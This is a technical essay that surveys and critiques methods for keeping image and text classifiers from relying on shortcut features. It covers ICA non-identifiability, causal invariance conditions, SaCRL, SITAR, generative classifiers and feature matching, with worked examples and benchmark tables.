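Suppose a core variable c and a shortcut s are independent, and we observe only a mixture of them. If the mixing is linear, independent component analysis (ICA) can usually recover both by looking for weighted sums of the observed numbers that are independent of each other. As Chen, Bello and colleagues (2024) restate in *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations*, the hidden variables must be independent, at most one may have a normal distribution, and the mixing matrix must have full column rank. ICA then recovers the variables up to their order and scale.

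This approach fails when the mixing is nonlinear. Let the core variable c and the shortcut s be independent standard normal variables, and rotate each point (c, s) around the origin by 90° times its distance from the origin. The point (1, 0) moves to (0, 1), and (2, 0) moves to (−2, 0). This transformation preserves areas and keeps each point on its circle around the origin, and the density is constant on each circle, so the new coordinates c′ and s′ are also independent standard normals. With a different mixing function, c′ and s′ explain the images as well as c and s do, but c′ depends on both the core variable and the shortcut.

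More data can't help distinguish the two explanations, because both imply the same distribution of images. Non-normal variables don't help either, since one can transform each continuous variable into a normal one, apply the swirl and transform back.

Shortcuts are an even harder case because they correlate with the core features. Looking for independent variables is therefore the wrong goal. Chen and colleagues note that when hidden variables influence one another, even linear ICA recovers only the independent noise terms behind them.

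*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) reviews three kinds of information that can make the hidden variables identifiable, meaning that the data determine them up to simple transformations. One is an auxiliary label, such as the environment. The identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE) of Khemakhem and colleagues requires the hidden variables to be independent only among examples with the same label, but their distributions must differ enough between labels. Using the label can rule out the swirl. For example, if s has a mean of 0 in one environment and 3 in another, the swirl gives independent coordinates only in the first.

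In the model that Rosenfeld and colleagues used to study IRM, core and shortcut variables are independent given the label and environment, so the label and environment together could serve as the auxiliary label. This usually requires the number of environments to grow with the number of hidden variables.

### Recovering the core features as a block

Paired views are another source of information. A pair might show the same bird on two backgrounds. Von Kügelgen and colleagues, whose result Behnam and Wang cite, call the shared part of such a pair its content and the part that changes its style. If g is an invertible mixing function, the two images are x = g(c, s) and x′ = g(c, s′), where c and s may each contain several variables. The core variables can then be recovered as follows:

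1. Train an encoder to give both images the same output. If it succeeds for every pair, and s′ can take any value whatever s was, the output depends only on c.
2. A constant output would also meet this requirement, so training must also spread the outputs as evenly as possible over a space with as many dimensions as c.
3. Under smoothness conditions, different values of c then have different outputs. The output is h(c), where h is some unknown invertible function.

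This recovers the core variables as a block, up to an invertible map h. It doesn't recover them individually, because h may mix them, for example by a swirl. The argument doesn't require linear mixing or independence between c and s.

The resulting representation separates core features from the shortcut, but not linearly. Isolating the block may require a highly nonlinear encoder, and h may distort the block itself. Suppose the sign of the first core variable determines the label. A straight line separates the classes in the original variables, but if h is a swirl, the boundary becomes a spiral, which a linear last layer can't represent. A nonlinear classifier can still fully recover the label, and it is safe to use here because the block contains no information about the shortcut beyond what the core features provide.

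The difficulty is finding suitable pairs, because the encoder treats anything that stays the same within every pair as content. Ordinary image augmentations, such as cropping or tinting, don't turn a lake into a different background, so the encoder treats the lake as content too. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, proved that augmentation would solve the problem for all the causal structures they consider if the transformations changed only the shortcut and produced every value it can take. Training for accuracy while requiring the same output for all versions of an input would then give the best predictor that the shortcut doesn't affect. They point out that in practice a transformation may also change the correct label, as when changing a bird's colour changes its species.

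### Interventions and natural experiments

Interventions change the causal mechanisms of some hidden variables but not others. Chen and colleagues observe that results on recovering hidden variables from interventions generally require an intervention on each variable in at least one environment. They instead identify only which variables' causal mechanisms changed between environments. Two environments are enough for this if the mixing is linear and the noise meets certain conditions.

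Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, allow nonlinear mixing and need few environments. Their model has d observed variables, x = f(n), where n is a list of d independent noise terms with positive densities. Each observed variable is a function of its own noise term and the observed variables that cause it. There are no causal cycles, hidden common causes or selection effects. The distributions of the noise terms differ between environments, but f stays the same.

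Let p₀ be the density of x in a base environment, and p₁ and p₂ its densities in two auxiliary environments. Let D₁ be the gradient of log p₀ − log p₁ and D₂ the gradient of log p₀ − log p₂. The theorem says that these three distributions determine the causal graph if:

- f is smooth and has a smooth inverse;
- every entry of D₂ is nonzero almost everywhere;
- for every variable that causes another, the ratio of its entries in D₁ and D₂ varies with the noise terms behind it and doesn't lose this dependence through a coincidental cancellation;
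- every independence among the observed variables and these ratios follows from the graph of how they arise from the noise terms.

The case of two variables shows how the proof works. Let x₁ = n₁ cause x₂ = f₂(x₁, n₂). The log density of x is the log density of the noise plus a term that measures how f stretches space. That term is the same in every environment, so it cancels in D₁ and D₂. In each, the entry for x₂ is then a function of n₂ times the rate at which n₂ changes with x₂. This rate is the same in D₁ and D₂, so the ratio of the two entries depends only on n₂ and is independent of x₁. The ratio for x₁ depends on both noise terms, as x₂ does, so it is not independent of x₂. Testing whether each ratio is independent of the other variable therefore shows which variable is the cause.

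Montagna and Locatello also proved that two sufficiently different auxiliary environments identify f itself, up to trivial changes, whereas the linear result of Rosenfeld and colleagues required more environments than shortcut dimensions. However, the theorem's assumptions suit shortcuts poorly. All the noise terms must shift between environments, but the core features in Rosenfeld and colleagues' model keep the same distribution. The theorem also excludes hidden common causes, which are a frequent source of shortcuts, and it requires densities, which a yes-or-no label lacks. For a photograph, the observed variables would be pixels, and the causal graph between them is of little interest.

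### The right invariance depends on the causal graph

It is often enough to find a representation that the shortcut doesn't affect, without recovering the hidden variables. IRM is a method for learning a representation whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Wang and Veitch show that this invariance is the right property for some causal structures but not for others.

They define the core part of an input as the part that would stay the same if the shortcut changed. They assume that a hidden common cause links the shortcut to the label, and that environments differ only in the distribution of this cause. Under these assumptions, the causal graph must belong to one of three families, and the core features satisfy a different invariance in each.

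**The label causes the core features.** Diabetic retinopathy damages blood vessels in the eye, and a network can detect this damage in photographs. Wang and Veitch discuss a system deployed in 11 clinics in Thailand, where the lighting also affected the photographs. Staff might leave the light on more often for patients with poor eyesight, and this habit might vary between clinics. In this example, the core features (the vessel damage) are independent of the environment (the clinic) given the label.

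**The core features cause the label, and the common cause affects the label only through them.** An example is predicting a disease from medical tests, some of which measure its causes and others its effects. Demographics influence the test results in ways that differ between hospitals. The label is independent of the environment given the core features, and IRM searches for features with this property.

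**The core features and the common cause both affect the label.** Suppose the task is to predict from a product review's text whether readers will find it helpful. People who read and write book reviews may be more upbeat than people who read and write electronics reviews, and upbeat readers may vote more generously. The writer's tone then predicts the votes without causing them. In this structure, the core features are independent of the environment.

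A made-up example with one yes-or-no core feature shows the effect of enforcing the wrong invariance. In the retinopathy case, 90% of ill and 10% of healthy patients have damaged vessels, and 50% of patients are ill in clinic A but 10% in clinic B. In the medical-test case, a risk factor is present in 50% of patients in one hospital and 10% in the other, and it raises the chance of disease from 10% to 90%. In the review case, half the book reviews and half the electronics reviews are detailed. Readers find 90% of detailed book reviews and 50% of other book reviews helpful, compared with 70% and 30% for electronics. Each cell gives the figures for the two environments.

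| Case | Share with the core feature | Share with it among positive labels | Share of positive labels among those with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy | 50%, 18% | 90%, 90% | 90%, 50% |
| Medical tests | 50%, 10% | 90%, 50% | 90%, 90% |
| Reviews | 50%, 50% | 64%, 70% | 90%, 70% |

In each row, only one pair of figures matches. In the retinopathy case, damaged vessels are more common in clinic A, so a representation can be independent of the environment only if it discards the core feature. Requiring independence given the label in the review case, or either wrong condition in the medical-test case, also forces the representation to discard the core feature.

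In the retinopathy and review cases, a representation fails IRM's condition whether it keeps or discards the core feature. Patients with damaged vessels have a 90% chance of illness in clinic A and a 50% chance in clinic B. A representation that ignores the vessels also fails, because the overall chance of illness is 50% in clinic A and 10% in clinic B.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues derived similar rules for data where the shortcut is annotated in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021). They proved that if the target label causes the features, any predictor that the shortcut doesn't affect is independent of the shortcut given the target label. If the features cause the target label and a common cause links the target label and the shortcut, such a predictor is independent of the shortcut without conditioning on the target label.

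These are the full-independence versions of task-conditional guardedness and linear guardedness, which He and colleagues proved incompatible when the label and shortcut are correlated. The causal graph therefore gives a reason to choose one over the other. In Waterbirds, the kind of bird determines its appearance, so the goal should be independence given the label.

Veitch and colleagues enforce the appropriate condition by penalising differences between the distributions of predictions. They warn that a predictor can meet this condition and still depend on the shortcut. For example, if y and the shortcut s are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the predictor ys is independent of s, but its output changes sign whenever s alone does.

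### SaCRL

Structure-agnostic causal representation learning (SaCRL), from Behnam and Wang, is meant for people who don't know the causal graph. It assumes no subspace split or linear mixing. Instead, it assumes that one of three causal graphs generated the data and tries to find out which while training the encoder. For the current representation z, it computes three violations, each of them an HSIC value:

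- V₁ measures the dependence between z and the environment after a regression has removed what the label predicts about each.
- V₂ measures the dependence between the label and the environment after a regression has removed what z predicts about each.
- V₃ measures the dependence between z and the environment directly.

Training minimises the loss in the environments where the model does worst, plus a penalty that is approximately a weighted average of the violations. The weight on Vₖ is proportional to exp(−βVₖ), so the least violated invariance gets the most weight. If the violations are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the weights are 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27 at β = 1, but 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at β = 10. β starts small and gradually increases during training, and the method selects the graph with the smallest final violation. The idea is that a representation can satisfy the correct invariance and still predict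 the label, whereas a wrong invariance is either impossible to satisfy or requires discarding useful information, as in the example above.

The theory requires environments that differ in the distribution of the features, of the features given the label, and of the label given the features. It also assumes that every independence in the data follows from the causal graph and that the noise in the regressions is additive. In one simulation, SaCRL found the right graph in 71.5% of runs with two environments and 89% with three.

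For a harder test, Behnam and Wang built five prediction problems from three published causal networks and ran SaCRL 20 times on each. It chose the correct graph in 75% to 95% of runs. A method that always gave the same answer would be right on at most three of the five problems. However, none of the problems had the structure in which the label causes the features, because the construction couldn't produce it.

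On a version of Colored MNIST, SaCRL reached 45.2% accuracy when the colours reversed, compared with 27.2% for ordinary training and 21.3% for IRM. This is worse than guessing, so the network probably still relied on colour. Behnam and Wang chose the penalty's strength based on accuracy in the test environment.

They count it as a success that SaCRL usually inferred that the label causes the features, and say that IRM enforces the wrong invariance here. But in the dataset's standard construction, only the colours differ between environments, and the joint distribution of digits and labels is the same in all of them. The digit therefore satisfies all three invariances, so the dataset can't show whether the choice between them matters.

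The other benchmarks test whether a classifier works on a new style or source of images. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of a frozen ResNet-18 with a small trainable network on top.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | IRM | SaCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 62.2 | 62.2 | 64.3 |
| VLCS (four photo collections) | 74.3 | 74.5 | 78.7 |
| OfficeHome (objects in four styles) | 56.5 | 56.1 | 59.6 |

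These gains are consistent but may disappear when the whole network is trained. The only test of this used photographs as the new style in PACS, and all three methods scored between 95.0% and 95.2%. This was an easy case because the network had been pretrained on photographs.

On PACS, SaCRL selected one graph when the held-out style was photographs or cartoons and another when it was paintings or sketches. In all four cases, a statistical test rejected even the invariance SaCRL had selected, so Behnam and Wang call the selected graph the closest of the three, not the true one.

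### Are there only three causal graphs?

Behnam and Wang say their three graphs cover every possibility if the learner observes only the features, label and environment, and if the environment acts through hidden common causes. But their first graph has an arrow directly from the environment to the features, which violates the second condition.

Their argument also considers only two possibilities, that the features cause the label or that the label causes the features. A hidden common cause could instead produce the whole relationship. For example, a barometer reading predicts a storm because air pressure affects both, but neither causes the other. Behnam and Wang's opening example includes a similar case, in which biomarkers share a genetic cause with a diagnosis. They assign this case to their second graph, although they define that graph by an arrow from the features to the label.

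Wang and Veitch's theorem covers only environments that differ in the distribution of a hidden common cause. It does not cover selection, which Veitch and colleagues treat separately. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies have that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict quality in the dataset even if no common cause links them. When the features cause the label, the appropriate invariance depends on whether the association comes from selection or a common cause. If it comes from selection and is purely spurious, predictions should be independent of the shortcut given the label, whereas with a common cause they should be independent of the shortcut unconditionally.

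SaCRL includes a test meant to detect when none of its three graphs fits the data, but the test isn't reliable. Behnam and Wang simulated data in which the features and the label influence each other equally, so none of the graphs is right. The average p-value was 0.18, above the usual 0.05 threshold for a warning. SaCRL still reached 73.9% accuracy on these data, compared with 61.2% for ordinary training, so its predictions can be useful even when the chosen graph is wrong.

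### Making the classifier insensitive to suspected shortcuts

SITAR, which Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, propose, leaves the shortcut in the representation and trains the classifier not to respond to it. It doesn't need linear mixing, shortcut labels, environments or examples where the shortcut fails. It assumes instead that a nonlinear encoder can give the shortcut its own entries, and that these entries correlate more strongly with the label than the core entries do. It works as follows:

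1. Train a β-VAE, an autoencoder that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. A penalty encourages the numbers to be independent.
2. Compute vⱼ, the absolute correlation of each entry j with the label.
3. Add random noise to each entry, with a standard deviation of αvⱼ, where α sets the overall strength.
4. Train the classifier to predict the label from the noisy entries and to give nearly the same output with and without the noise.

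For a linear score w · z, the noise changes the score by an average squared amount of

α²(v₁²w₁² + v₂²w₂² + …).

Penalising this change therefore discourages large weights on entries that correlate strongly with the label. Pal and colleagues proved an approximate version of this result for nonlinear classifiers and small noise, in which the penalty applies to the classifier's slope and curvature along each entry.

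Colored MNIST fits the assumption by construction. In Pal and colleagues' version, the colour matches the label in 90% of the training images and the digit matches it in 75%, so their correlations with the label are 0.8 and 0.5. If each had one entry, the penalty on the colour's weight would be 2.56 times as large as on the digit's. On test images with the colours reversed, accuracy was 71.5% with SITAR and 27.3% with ordinary training. When colour matched the label in every training image, SITAR still reached 70.3%, while a model trained the ordinary way got every test image wrong. Adding equal noise to all entries didn't help.

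On Waterbirds, the assumption is doubtful. The bird determines the label, so a single entry for the bird would have a correlation of 1 with the label, compared with about 0.87 for the background, and SITAR would penalise the bird more than the background. SITAR can work only if the encoder spreads the bird over several entries that each correlate weakly with the label. When Pal and colleagues removed the rare groups from the training set and worked from pixels, SITAR's worst-group accuracy was 31.0%, compared with 23.9% for ordinary training. On CelebA, the corresponding accuracies were 58.9% and 27.5%.

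They attribute the poor result on Waterbirds to the difficulty of giving a complex background its own entries. When they used a pretrained encoder and kept the rare groups, worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training and 86.7% for a method that gives extra weight to the examples an ordinary network misclassifies.

Step 1 is fragile because training an autoencoder without labels does not, in general, favour the true variables over a swirled version of them. Making the entries of its representation independent is also the wrong goal when core and shortcut are correlated. But Pal and colleagues found that SITAR failed on Colored MNIST when the independence penalty was too weak, because several entries then contained colour.

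### Generative classifiers

A generative classifier learns the probability of the image given each label and uses Bayes' rule to choose a label, whereas an ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the image. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that a generative classifier has to learn core features because it must account for the whole image. The approach makes no assumption about directions or subspaces and needs no shortcut labels or environments.

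For images, they train a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise from an image given the image's label. To classify a new image, they add noise to it, use the network to remove the noise under each possible label, and choose the label that gives the smallest error. For text, they train a language model on texts that each begin with their label, and choose the label that makes a new text most probable.

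Qiu and colleagues showed that in ordinary classifiers, a strong shortcut weakens the gradient that drives learning of the core feature. Li and colleagues measured gradients on CivilComments and found that gradients from the common groups soon vanished in an ordinary classifier but not in a generative one. Adding a general text-prediction task to the ordinary classifier didn't help, so the generative classifier's advantage doesn't come from learning better features alone.

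The table gives accuracy in percent for networks trained from scratch. "Shifted" means accuracy on the worst group or, for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images labelled for tumours, on images from unseen hospitals. For FMoW, a set of satellite images, it means accuracy on the worst region in later years.

| Dataset | Ordinary: usual test | Ordinary: shifted | Generative: usual test | Generative: shifted |
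|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 50.5 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 27.5 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 53.3 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The improvement on Waterbirds is very large for a method that is given no information about backgrounds. The advantage on CelebA is smaller than it looks, because retraining an ordinary classifier's last layer on data with balanced classes gave 68.9%. On CivilComments, the generative classifier lost almost 11 points on the usual test.

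A simple example from Li and colleagues shows when the approach should work. The core feature is y plus normal noise with standard deviation σ, and the shortcut is y with probability 0.9 and −y otherwise (taking the shortcut's scale as 1). There are also many irrelevant features. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier, models each class as a normal distribution with a shared covariance matrix. With unlimited data, it weights each useful feature by the difference between its class means, divided by its variance within a class. The ratio of core weight to shortcut weight is then

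(1/σ²) : (0.8/0.36).

At σ = 0.15, the ratio is 44.4 to 2.2, so the classifier nearly ignores the shortcut. At σ = 0.6, it is 2.8 to 2.2. In Li and colleagues' simulations, the generative classifier had far better worst-group accuracy than logistic regression at σ = 0.15, but at σ = 0.6 it did worse on both the usual test and the worst group.

So generative classifiers favour features that vary little within a class, and the core feature may not be one of them. Even a perfect generative model would fail on Colored MNIST, because Bayes' rule gives the best predictions for the training distribution, in which colour is informative. If the digit indicates label 1 and is right 75% of the time, while the colour indicates label 0 and is right 90% of the time, the probability of label 1 is

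0.75 × 0.1 / (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9) = 25%.

The classifier would rely on the colour. It would also need a lot of computation, because a diffusion model has to process each image many times for every possible label. Li and colleagues call the amount currently required impractical.

### Imitating an intervention on the shortcut

An experimenter could break the link between label and shortcut by setting the shortcut at random. Li and Xie (2025), in *Feature Matching Intervention*, try to imitate this by choosing a subset of the training data. They train one network in the ordinary way and assume that it has learned the shortcut. They then group the examples by the label this network predicts, keep equal numbers of each true label within each group, and train a second network on these examples.

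Suppose the first network classifies images by colour, and 85 of the 100 images it assigns to class 1 belong there. The method keeps the 15 misclassified images and 15 of the 85 correct ones. After it does the same for class 0, colour no longer predicts the label, but the digit still does.

The method needs only one training environment, and the mixing function can be any invertible function. The theory's one remaining linear assumption is that a linear boundary in the hidden core variables determines the label, apart from random flips that occur at the same rate everywhere. The theory also assumes that the first network uses only the shortcut, and that the core and shortcut variables cover the same range of values in every environment. Under these assumptions and a few technical ones, the second network has the lowest possible error in the worst environment.

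On Colored MNIST, Li and Xie trained on two of the three environments and tested on the third. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Share of wrong colours in the test environment | Ordinary training | Feature matching |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49.9 | 27.0 |
| 20% | 53.3 | 47.5 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 57.9 |

In the last row, colour is a strong shortcut in both training environments, and matching helps a lot. In the other two rows, one training environment has mostly correct colours and the other mostly wrong ones, so colour predicts the label less well overall than the digit does. If the first network learns the digit, matching removes the digit's link to the label and keeps the colour's. In the row with 10% wrong colours in the test environment, the two training environments together have 55% wrong colours, so a network trained on the matched data could learn to predict the opposite of the label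 the colour indicates. It would then do worse than chance in the test environment, as the method did.

Li and Xie suggest that the method may have lost too many examples. The first network may also have learned a mixture of digit and colour, since ordinary training reached only about 50%.

On Waterbirds, Li and Xie tested on landbirds over water, a combination they had excluded from training. Their method scored 64.8%, compared with 54.8% for ordinary training. The best competitor, which penalises differences between the representations of randomly chosen halves of each batch, scored 68.6%.

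Li and Xie propose testing whether the first network learned the shortcut by checking whether the relation between its predictions and the true labels changes in a new environment. They recommend matching only if it does. The test requires labelled data from a second environment, although the method itself needs only one. The relation can also change when the network has learned a core feature. In the retinopathy example, damaged vessels mean a 90% chance of illness in one clinic and 50% in the other, so the test would lead to matching, which would remove the core feature.
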